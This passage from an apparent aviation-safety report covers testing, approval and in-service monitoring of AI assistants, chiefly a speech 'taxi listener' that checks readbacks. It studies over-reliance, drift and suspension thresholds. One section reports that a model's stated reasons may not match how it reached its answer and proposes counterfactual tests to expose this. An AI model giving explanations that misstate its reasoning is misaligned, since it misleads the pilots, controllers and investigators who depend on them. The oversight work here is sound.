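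These groups are small. If the AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 1 versus 6 about 2% of the time, and a gap as wide as 1 versus 4 about 14% of the time. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that one version misled pilots, but weak evidence about the other two.

In the other two scenarios, the AI recommended the airport that nearly all pilots would have chosen without it, so it seemed to make no difference. A simulator trial cannot reveal over-reliance if all the advice is good. Even a version with no recommendation could bias pilots against usable airports, because it highlighted slightly wet runways in red. An assistant that only sorts or highlights notices would need testing for the same effect.

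*Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* reports a more encouraging result, that advice improved accuracy with little misuse. Its 24 participants each made 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft would come too close together, either alone or with an aid that was right 90% of the time. But the aid's frequent errors regularly reminded participants to check it. The listener would miss only about three wrong readbacks a day across the whole example airport, so a controller could go for several shifts without noticing a miss.

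Researchers distinguish compliance (acting on an alert) from reliance (assuming that all is well when there is no alert). *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research indicating that misses and false alarms affect the two differently. In the break-even calculation, *a* depends on compliance and *q*₁ on reliance, so an applicant should measure them separately. A trust questionnaire would not be enough, because people may act differently under pressure than they say they will.

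High workload probably makes over-reliance worse. SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), a report from a European research project, warns that repeated use of advisory tools under high workload may lead controllers to accept advice too readily. It also found that the project's assistant for en-route controllers showed no measure of uncertainty. Another of the project's tools warned pilots of unstable approaches, but pilots in focus groups said they usually recognised these themselves and knew how to respond. Such warnings take some of the pilots' attention even when they add no new information.

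Good advice can also leave people less able to continue on their own. INSEAD Knowledge describes an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. Although the AI's advice was highly accurate, Knowledge at Wharton reports that players performed worse after following it. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect. A crew that accepts a suggested airport without studying the alternatives could face a similar problem if the assistant fails and the weather then closes that airport. Chess is only loosely comparable to flying, but a simulator could test this directly.

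To measure *q*₁ for the listener, testers could have controllers handle simulated traffic with the listener on, and include a few wrong readbacks that it does not flag. Twenty controllers with three such readbacks each would give 60 cases. If the controllers missed 18, the measured rate would be 30%. Assuming the cases are independent, testers could then be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 41%, which is under the careful tower's break-even value of 50%. The wrong readbacks should be hard ones of the kind the listener actually misses, and controllers should not know how many to expect.

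Airports need a separate exercise to test how well controllers take over from the listener. At NATS, Britain's main air traffic provider, instructors already use a four-point scale to grade trainees in simulators on safety, planning, communication and other competencies. Carvell and colleagues adapted this assessment for AI agents but left out communication and human factors. An airport could apply the full human version to controllers who use the listener, switch the listener off midway through a busy 30-minute exercise, and compare the grades before and after.

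### Explanations for users and investigators

People can check an output more easily if they can see what it is based on. EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Operational explainability gives users understandable information about how the system reached a result. Development and post-operations explainability helps engineers, authorities and investigators understand the system's behaviour before approval and after an incident.

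EASA wants users to get explanations that are clear, relevant, timely, valid and suitably detailed. An explanation is relevant if it lets the user judge whether the output is appropriate. EASA considers specific explanations necessary from level 1B upwards, which would include the flight-deck and maintenance assistants. The listener is at level 1A, so existing guidance on display design would be enough.

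A language model produces its stated reasons the same way it produces its answer, by choosing probable words, so the reasons may not match the calculation behind the answer. In Darrell and colleagues' tests, for example, a model's reasoning and its final answer did not always agree.

EASA states its objective on validity in one sentence and suggests no method. The test suggested for flight-recorder explanations, changing a stated fact and rerunning the case, would also work here. Suppose the flight-deck assistant recommends an airport because it has the longest runway, and the tester shortens that runway in the data. If the assistant recommends the same airport for the same reason, the stated reason is false. If it gives a new reason, the first may have been genuine but not decisive.

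The tester should also change an irrelevant detail that the explanation does not mention, such as the order in which the airports are listed. If the recommendation changes, the explanation left out something that affected it. If an assistant passes many such tests, its explanations are useful for predicting its behaviour in those cases, but they do not reveal how it reached any particular answer.

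Users may not need to know what happened inside the model. A crew can judge a summary by reading the notice it links to. For the listener, the best explanation is probably the two conflicting items, "27L" and "27R", with a button that replays the audio. This meets EASA's test of relevance and does not depend on the model explaining its own output.

Longer explanations could do harm. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites research that links stronger over-reliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations. EASA also warns that users may not be able to absorb a long explanation in a critical situation. Veyrié and Kebir held workshops with expert controllers to work out, among other things, how selective explanations should be (*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, 2026). Their display shows what the automation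 is doing, what it proposes and who is in charge of each task, and gives only short reasons.

EASA suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detail, and that they could adjust the level themselves where the design allows it. This is sensible for experienced users, but those who trust the system most are also the most likely to miss its errors, so no setting should hide the original source.

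EASA also wants systems to indicate their confidence, based on a measurement or calculation of uncertainty. A model's statement that it is "95% certain" does not qualify unless the developer has compared such statements with actual error rates.

Investigators need a record of what the system did more than they need the model's explanation of it. EASA expects recording to start automatically, no later than when the system starts, and to capture enough to reconstruct the order of inputs, outputs and interactions with the user. On an aircraft, the memory holding this record should survive a crash. For a language model, the record should include the prompt, the retrieved documents, the model version and the settings, so that engineers can rerun a frozen model and vary the inputs to find out what caused an error. The model's stated reasons are also worth recording, but investigators should treat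 them as another output to investigate.

### What aviation professionals think

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports on EASA's survey of 231 aviation professionals, which closed in January 2024. Respondents read eight hypothetical scenarios and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. The average across all ratings was 4.4, slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4.

| Scenario | Average rating |
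|---|---|
| AI assigns airlines to airport terminals | 4.88 |
| A controller works with an AI controller | 4.71 |
| AI assigns crew members to flights | 4.56 |
| AI starts a go-around | 4.46 |
| Speech recognition works better for some voices than others | 4.43 |
| AI supports maintenance | 4.36 |
| AI monitors a pilot's body to judge workload | 4.18 |
| A controller takes over after AI has long done the work | 3.62 |

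Of the respondents, 171 (74%) rejected at least one scenario. In the speech scenario, the most relevant to the listener, 45% accepted the system and 29% did not. Some respondents feared that constant correction would put pressure on people with non-standard accents. A listener that raised more false alerts for some accents than for others could create this pressure, even if its average rate met the 1% limit.

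The low rating for monitoring a pilot's body matters because sensors could show whether users have time to check an assistant's output. Of the 175 studies Yiu and colleagues reviewed, 59 assessed human performance, including workload and fatigue. Pilots and controllers may accept such measurements in a short simulator study but reject them in daily work.

The takeover scenario ranked last, but this result is harder to interpret because its questions were about respondents' comfort with their own manual skills, while those in the scenario about working with an AI controller were about the AI. The low score therefore shows respondents' doubt about being ready to take over more than dislike of the technology.

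The survey is also a limited guide to what front-line staff want. It was open for three weeks to people with a professional link to AI, about 17% of respondents worked for national authorities, and the answers are almost three years old. Even so, at least 80% of respondents wanted regulation in every scenario that included a question about it.

### Training and loss of skill

In the takeover scenario, controllers supervised an AI system that needed their help about once a year, and they practised in a simulator every three months. Then a cyberattack disabled the system during heavy traffic. Many respondents thought the simulator training was inadequate. Among 103 comments about competence, the most common request was for regular manual practice, which appeared 30 times.

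Evidence from medicine suggests that the concern about losing skills through reliance on AI is reasonable. Fortune (2025) reports that endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera, performed worse when they no longer had an AI tool. Romańczyk, one of the researchers, speculated that the doctors had become used to looking for the green box the tool used to mark suspicious areas. Fortune compares this to the 2009 Air France crash, which killed 228 people, but a single accident cannot show how fast skills fade.

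The obvious remedy is to switch the listener off regularly, but this would leave more errors uncorrected. Under the error budget's assumptions, turning it off one day in ten would raise the number of uncorrected errors at the example airport from 438 a year to about 832. Simulator practice avoids those extra errors but is less realistic, so it would be sensible to combine frequent simulator sessions with some live practice in quiet periods. Live practice is safer for mechanics, who could write down their own diagnosis before opening the assistant. This would also give the organisation a record of how well they do without it.

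Training should cover the assistant's weaknesses as well as how to operate it. The controllers in *Trustworthy AI* learned where their tools were unreliable through daily use and by talking to colleagues. A new model version can suddenly change where the assistant is unreliable, so users need examples of the new version's errors before it goes into service. EASA also expects training to cover what users should do when the system reports low confidence or an input outside its domain. For the listener, this would mean practising what to do when "not checked" appears on several calls in a row.

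The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system only as far as its performance justifies. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a position paper by the European and international pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA, discusses this topic. One practical way to check calibration is to measure whether users override wrong outputs more often than right ones. A crew that accepts or rejects every output is poorly calibrated, and one that rejects them all gets no benefit from the assistant.

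### Who answers for a decision

Keeping a person in charge can also leave that person with the blame. The SafeTeam Consortium reports that controllers are currently liable for the decisions they make, and that nobody has clearly defined how developers, air traffic providers and controllers share accountability when an assistant contributes to an incident.

EASA's survey described an AI controller that let two aircraft get too close while its human colleague was coordinating traffic. Berlenga reports whom respondents would hold responsible and whom they would hold accountable.

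| Party | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic provider | 34.2% | 39.0% |
| Designer of the AI | 22.9% | 13.0% |
| Approving or overseeing authority | 15.6% | 27.3% |
| Manufacturer of the AI | 14.7% | 15.2% |
| Human controller | 12.6% | 5.6% |

Most respondents placed the responsibility on organisations. One wrote, "I would fear that any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine." This answer was easy to give because, in the scenario, the AI made the decisions and the human had a different task. Respondents might judge a controller more harshly for ignoring a correct alert from the taxi listener.

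It would be fair to divide responsibility according to what each party can control. The developer should be responsible for the model's performance in its declared conditions, and the provider for training, staffing and the decision to keep using a listener with too many false alerts. The controller should be responsible for acting reasonably on what they could hear and see. If a recording has static where the runway number should be and the display showed no warning, disciplining the controller would not prevent the next error. It could also discourage others from reporting the listener's mistakes, and the provider needs those reports to measure how often it fails.

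## Trials, the approval decision and monitoring in service

Tests on recordings measure how often a frozen model is wrong, and simulator exercises show how controllers respond to it over a few hours. Neither shows how the system performs in live traffic or how people use it after a year. A sensible airport therefore introduces the taxi listener in stages, and lets it influence real operations only after the earlier stages have produced good results.

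### Five stages from recordings to wide use

The criteria in this table are illustrative.

| Stage | Question | To enter | To leave | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | How often is it wrong? | Frozen version, written definition, agreed limits | Passes every acceptance test | Whether live audio and data feeds work |
| Simulator | Can controllers use it, and cope when it fails? | Recorded tests passed | Controllers catch enough of its misses and work safely after a switch-off | Habits that form over months |
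| Shadow operation | Is it as accurate on live traffic? | One-way data link, final hardware | Same limits met on live calls | How people react to alerts |
| Limited use | Do fewer errors go uncorrected? | Approval with limits, trained controllers, suspension rules | A measured benefit on one frequency | Very rare failures, other airports |
| Wider use | Does the benefit last? | Local tests at each new site | None, because monitoring continues | That no rare failure remains |

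Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, uses a simulator to test AI agents that direct aircraft. Carvell and colleagues let the agents practise on about 30 exercises from the course for new controllers but kept the final exercises hidden. An instructor watches three half-hour runs and reports on each, and a certified assessor then judges the reports together. There is no fixed pass mark, and an agent may fail for a pattern of errors but is unlikely to fail for one small slip.

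*Exploring the potential of AI*, CANSO's interview with Richard Cannon of NATS, reports that the agents failed their first exam. The team had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could run in real time, and it then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork. Cannon blames a lack of processing power and considers the design sound. But an authority would have to judge the version that can keep up with traffic, because controllers would use that one. The two agents Carvell and colleagues describe use written rules and mathematical optimisation, so the result doesn't show how well language models would do. A listener could still fail for a similar reason if its developer finished the accuracy tests and then switched to a smaller model to meet the two-second limit.

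### Why shadow operation misses changes in behaviour

Project Bluebird also planned a shadow trial for 2026. Karp and Iannotta report that live flight data would leave the control centre over a one-way link. An agent would then direct digital copies of the aircraft while controllers handled the real ones. The comparison becomes less reliable once the agent turns an aircraft that the controller leaves alone, because the two traffic pictures then differ and the result depends on how well the simulation predicts what would have happened next.

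The listener is easier to test in shadow mode because its alerts do not move aircraft. Software logs each alert that the controller would have seen, and reviewers compare the log with the recordings. They can also see which errors the controller corrected unaided, so the trial measures the controller's miss rate and how often the controller and the listener miss the same error. *The Closed Runway Operation Prevention Device* (Chen and Kopald, 2015) describes a field demonstration of speech recognition during live tower operations at Washington Dulles airport, though recognising a closed runway's name is a much narrower task than checking readbacks.

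The trial's length depends on how rare the errors are. *Lessons Learned from the Speech Recognition and Understanding project HAAWAII* (Jameel and Helmke, 2023) puts readback errors at 1–4% and the share that controllers fail to detect at 40–60%. At those rates, the example airport, with 3,000 critical instructions a day, would have 12 to 72 uncorrected errors daily. A tower with the same traffic, where 1% of readbacks are wrong and controllers miss only 5% of those, would have 1.5. Finding the 61 uncorrected errors needed for the acceptance test at that tower would take about 41 days and 122,000 exchanges. Listening to those exchanges, at ten seconds each, would take roughly 340 hours.

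If reviewers save time by checking only the exchanges that triggered an alert, they will find every false alert but none of the errors that failed to trigger one.

Shadow operation cannot show whether controllers would rely too much on alerts or be annoyed by false ones, because they never see the alerts. In the careful tower, a shadow trial might predict 55 uncorrected errors a year, when complacency could raise the number to 657, above the 548 without a listener. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues argue more generally, in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, that an AI system's safety depends on the people, procedures and other systems around it, and so is not an intrinsic property of the system.

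The flight-deck assistant is difficult to evaluate because there are few real cases. If crews need it once in 1,000 flight hours, an airline that flies 300,000 hours a year gets only 300 real uses annually. In shadow operation, the assistant could produce a summary on every flight as if the crew were about to divert. This would provide far more data, but without the time pressure of a real diversion. The maintenance assistant can run in shadow if mechanics finish the manual's procedure before anyone opens the assistant's suggestions.

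### Measuring the benefit in limited use

Limited use is the first stage at which the airport can find out whether the listener helps, provided it plans a comparison. It could run the listener for 20 days, switch it off for 20, and have reviewers count the uncorrected errors in both periods.

In the careful tower, they would expect about 30 errors in the period without the listener. With it, they would expect about three if controllers stayed careful and about 36 if controllers became complacent. A fall from 30 to three would be unmistakable, but a rise from 30 to 36 could easily be chance, so the trial could not prove that the listener was doing harm. The airport should stop anyway, because the trial would not have shown a benefit.

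Longer periods give over-reliance more time to develop but make it harder to separate the listener's effect from changes in traffic. Repeating the comparison after six months would help with both problems.

*HUCAN*, by Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, presents a European project's proposal to rate a design's maturity on two scales, one for the technology and one for its readiness for its users. Separate scales suit the listener, which could be accurate enough for limited use long before anyone knows how controllers will treat it.

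### A compact safety case for the listener

The overall claim is that the listener reduces the number of wrong taxi readbacks that go uncorrected at the example airport and adds no serious new hazard. The test results in this table are invented.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumption | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It catches most errors that controllers miss | Real missed errors, tested from audio to display, predict performance in service | Missed 2 of 61 real errors and none of 300 staged runway errors | Future calls resemble the test calls | Few emergency calls |
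| Controllers act on its alerts | People heed alerts that are usually right | 18 false alerts in 3,000 correct readbacks; controllers acted on 57 of 60 true alerts in a simulator | They do the same on a busy frequency | No data beyond three months |
| Controllers can work without it | They did so before | Same grades before and after a switch-off | They keep practising | No data on skills after a year |
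| They know when it has not checked a call | They can only take over a check if they know it is theirs | "Not checked" appeared in all 60 tests with unreadable audio | The display works | The runway radar alarm uses the same screen |
| The tower uses the version that passed | Results apply only to the same model, prompt and settings | Matching file fingerprints every night | Nobody can bypass the check | Pretraining data unknown |

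Two misses in 61 support a miss rate below 10%, while controllers alone leave 40% of wrong readbacks uncorrected. The margin is wide enough that the overall claim could still hold if some of the assumptions were wrong. The same evidence would be much less convincing in the careful tower.

The people who write a safety case usually want the approval and can easily collect only evidence that supports it, so a reviewer could reasonably start with the last two columns. Each gap should lead to a further test, a limit on use or something to monitor. Here, the shared screen needs a separate warning light, and the switch-off exercise should be repeated after a year because data on skills is lacking.

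### Applying the regulator's questions

EASA's September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities lists questions for early discussions with applicants. The second column summarizes these questions, and the other two columns apply them to the listener.

| Area | EASA's questions | A good answer | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended function | What task does it support, what decision may it influence, where are its limits, and what should it not be used for? | It compares four items on one frequency; silence confirms nothing | "It assists with communications" |
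| Safety impact | What risk does it add? Does the evidence cover normal, abnormal and edge cases, and link to the safety assessment? | Limits derived from the error budget, with results for each group of calls | "It is 99% accurate" |
| AI assurance | How did the developer select, label and protect representative data, and verify performance, generalisation and robustness? | Test calls recorded after the model was frozen | A public test set of unknown overlap with the training data |
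| Human role | How do alerts, explanations, override and training work? Is the role realistic, and who is responsible? | Measured miss rates with the listener on, and a practised switch-off | "The controller is always in the loop" |
| Monitoring | How will anyone detect decline, drift, cyber threats, misuse and incidents? | Named measures, thresholds and a person who can suspend use | "Users will tell us" |
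| Authority access | What expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence does the authority need? What needs independent assessment? | A frozen copy that the authority can test itself | Slides from the supplier |

EASA offers no scores or pass marks, so the authority still has to reach a decision from the answers. The findings below suggest how it might do so.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
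| The listener meets its limits in every group, and an independent test agrees | Approve for the defined use |
| It meets them on one frequency, but nobody has tested the others | Approve for that frequency only |
| It performs badly on overlapping calls but reliably detects them | Approve, with "not checked" for those calls |
| It misses far more errors with one accent and cannot tell when this is happening | Refuse |
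| The supplier can replace the model without notice | Refuse for this use |
| The airport plans to remove a controller because of the listener | Refuse, and ask for a new safety assessment |

A limit on use helps only if someone can enforce it. An airport can switch the listener off at night or confine it to one frequency, but it cannot send pilots with a particular accent elsewhere. A weakness with overlapping calls can therefore lead to approval with limits, but a weakness with an accent should lead to refusal, even if the overall error rates are the same.

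By the same reasoning, an authority could approve a flight-deck tool that only sorts notices and a maintenance assistant that finds manual pages but does not replace an inspection.

### Recording what the system did

EASA's 2024 concept paper separates recording for the operator's safety management, for the developer's performance checks, and for official accident investigations, though a single recorder may serve all three. EASA notes that it is often better to send the data to a dedicated recording system than to store it in the AI system. A separate recorder can also keep working when the AI system fails, which is when investigators will most want the data.

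For each exchange, the listener's record should contain:

- the original audio of both messages, with synchronised times
- the call sign, route, holding point and runway that the model extracted from each
- the output on the display, including "not checked", and when it appeared
- the controller's response, such as replaying the audio or dismissing the alert
- the versions of the model, prompt, software and airport map

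Records of exchanges without alerts are as important as records of alerts. If the airport stored only alerts, investigators could not find out how the listener had interpreted an incorrect readback that it accepted.

EASA also suggests recording the user's actions at the workstation where necessary, for instance with images. Controllers may object because, although an official safety investigation aims to prevent accidents and does not assign responsibility to individuals, an employer could use the same recordings to discipline them. Before switching on the recorder, the airport should agree with its staff on who may see the recordings.

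### Detecting drift

Drift is a gradual change in a system's inputs or performance. A new airline might bring unfamiliar accents, or a worn microphone might add noise. EASA wants applicants to define measures, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. For aircraft, it suggests adapting an existing method based on required maintenance checks. For other areas, it acknowledges that specific guidance is still to be developed, so an airport would have to design its own scheme for the listener.

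Software can easily track inputs, including noise levels, speech rate, the mix of airlines and the share of calls marked "not checked". A change in any of these is a reason to investigate but does not prove that errors have increased. The number of alerts is just as ambiguous, since it can fall either because pilots make fewer mistakes or because the listener misses more of them.

Reviewing a random sample of calls without alerts is more direct, but slow. If the listener misses three wrong readbacks a day, a reviewer who checks 100 of these calls daily will find about three misses a month. If the miss rate doubled, the reviewer would find about six a month, but even at the original rate, chance would produce six or more in about one month in twelve.

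The airport can add a faster check by replaying the same 300 recorded errors every night. If the model is frozen and random word selection is turned off, the answers should not change, so any difference points to a fault in the software, settings or hardware. This check cannot detect a change in the traffic, so the airport also needs the random sample.

### When to suspend the listener

Thresholds for investigation have to allow for ordinary variation. A listener that exactly meets the 1% limit on false alerts raises about 30 false alerts a day. If the threshold were 35 a day, the airport would start an unnecessary investigation about every five days. A threshold of 45 would cause roughly two a year.

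| Measure | Investigate | Suspend |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 45 in a day | 90 in a day |
| Late alerts | Any | Five in an hour |
| Nightly replay | Any changed answer | A runway error that it used to catch |
| Status light | Any failed self-test | Light shows "working" during an outage |
| File fingerprints | Not applicable | Any mismatch |

Suspending a system can increase risk. At the example airport, suspending the listener would raise the number of uncorrected errors from about one a day to 12. If controllers had come to rely on the listener and missed 60% of errors by ear instead of 40%, the number would be 18 a day. The airport should therefore suspend the listener quickly when it misleads people about whether it is working, but more cautiously when it only catches fewer errors than before. The threshold for suspending the flight-deck assistant can be lower, because crews still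 have the original notices.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

The most useful near miss for the listener is a wrong readback that the listener accepted but the controller caught. Because nothing bad happens, a busy controller has little reason to report it. A single button that marks the last exchange for review would help.

The airport can check whether people use the reporting system by comparing the number of reports with the number expected. If the listener misses three errors a day and controllers catch 60% of those, there should be about 54 reports a month. If there are only five, most of these events are going unrecorded, and the airport should not take the low number as evidence of safety.

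EASA also expects a process through which suppliers, users and others can report vulnerabilities, risks or bias. Airports also need to share these reports with each other, because every copy of a model version has the same weaknesses. Aircraft manufacturers must already collect and investigate reports of possible unsafe conditions, and an authority can order a correction. The supplier of a general-purpose model may have no such duty, so the contract should require it to pass on known faults and help investigate new ones.

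### Updates and frozen approvals

The amount of retesting depends on what has changed.

| Change | Retest | New shadow operation |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | All acceptance tests on new recordings, then simulator exercises | Yes, in full |
| Prompt | All tests on recordings | Yes, but shorter if results barely change |
| Manual revision in the maintenance assistant | Searches for changed pages and a sample of unchanged ones; a check that the old revision is gone | Not if the results hold |
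| New taxiway or renamed holding point | Map checks and staged calls with the new names | Yes, with "not checked" for affected routes |

Suppliers release new models far more often than authorities can repeat a full approval. If a supplier releases a version every three months and approval takes six, the approved version will always be about two releases behind.

One response is to keep using the approved version unchanged, which is called pinning. The approval evidence remains valid, and controllers get to know the system's weaknesses. But known errors remain, and the supplier may stop supporting the model. EASA also warns that an AI application's initial protection against attack may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology, because nobody has yet found defences that work in all cases. Attackers may learn how to fool a pinned listening system even if its accuracy on ordinary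 calls doesn't change.

The applicant and the authority can instead agree on a change plan in advance. The plan specifies what may change, which tests the new version must pass, and how the operator will return to the old one. Improvements then arrive sooner, and the authority does not have to negotiate each one.

Such a plan can let a bad version through if the supplier gets many attempts. Suppose ten successive versions each miss 10% of wrong readbacks, which is exactly the limit. Each has about a 5% chance of passing the 61-case test by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require new recordings for each.

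The plan also needs a limit on new failures. Even if a new version reduces misses from 150 to 100 on the same 3,000 errors, 40 of the 100 might be errors that the old version caught. Controllers have learned where the old version was weak, so they would not expect these misses.

EASA described a controlled update process to Halldale but left open whether the authority has to approve each new version. EASA's concept paper adds that AI may need new criteria for classifying design changes. For now, it seems best to keep the model and prompt fixed and to use pre-agreed plans for updating manuals and airport maps, because these have to change regularly and ordinary software can verify much of the result. When a new model is worth having, the airport can run it in shadow on the same live calls while controllers continue to use the old one.

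### What authorities lack

The authority needs to be able to judge the evidence from trials and monitoring, but few people understand machine learning, tower operations and human factors equally well. EASA suggests that authorities set up a contact point or a group that covers safety, operations, certification, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors. It also suggests that they find out where AI is already in use, including inside the authority, and hold early technical discussions that bind neither side.

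These steps are inexpensive, but a small authority may still be unable to hire anyone who can question a model supplier on equal terms. It could rely on a larger authority's review of the model and concentrate on local matters such as accents, taxi routes and staffing.

Getting access to evidence is harder. EASA wants outside parties, especially the approving authority, to be able to audit safety-related AI systems. An airport can open its own records to them but not its supplier's. A supplier that refuses to hand over training records might let inspectors read them on its premises or let an independent laboratory examine them. If it refuses both, the authority should treat the evidence as missing and limit the system to less critical uses.

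Authorities also need test sets that applicants have never seen. Collecting a set is expensive for a single tower, so several authorities could share the cost of a common one and add local recordings for each airport. They should run the tests on a computer they control so that the supplier can't get the recordings.

Outsiders cannot check whether a hidden test is fair. Project Bluebird cannot publish its exam exercises, so Carvell and colleagues plan to release an equivalent open set. To test whether examiners agree, they also had at least seven instructors independently mark each of 19 runs by trainees and AI agents. Authorities could do the same with a sample of readbacks before using them to fail a system, since examiners may disagree about shortened or reordered ones.
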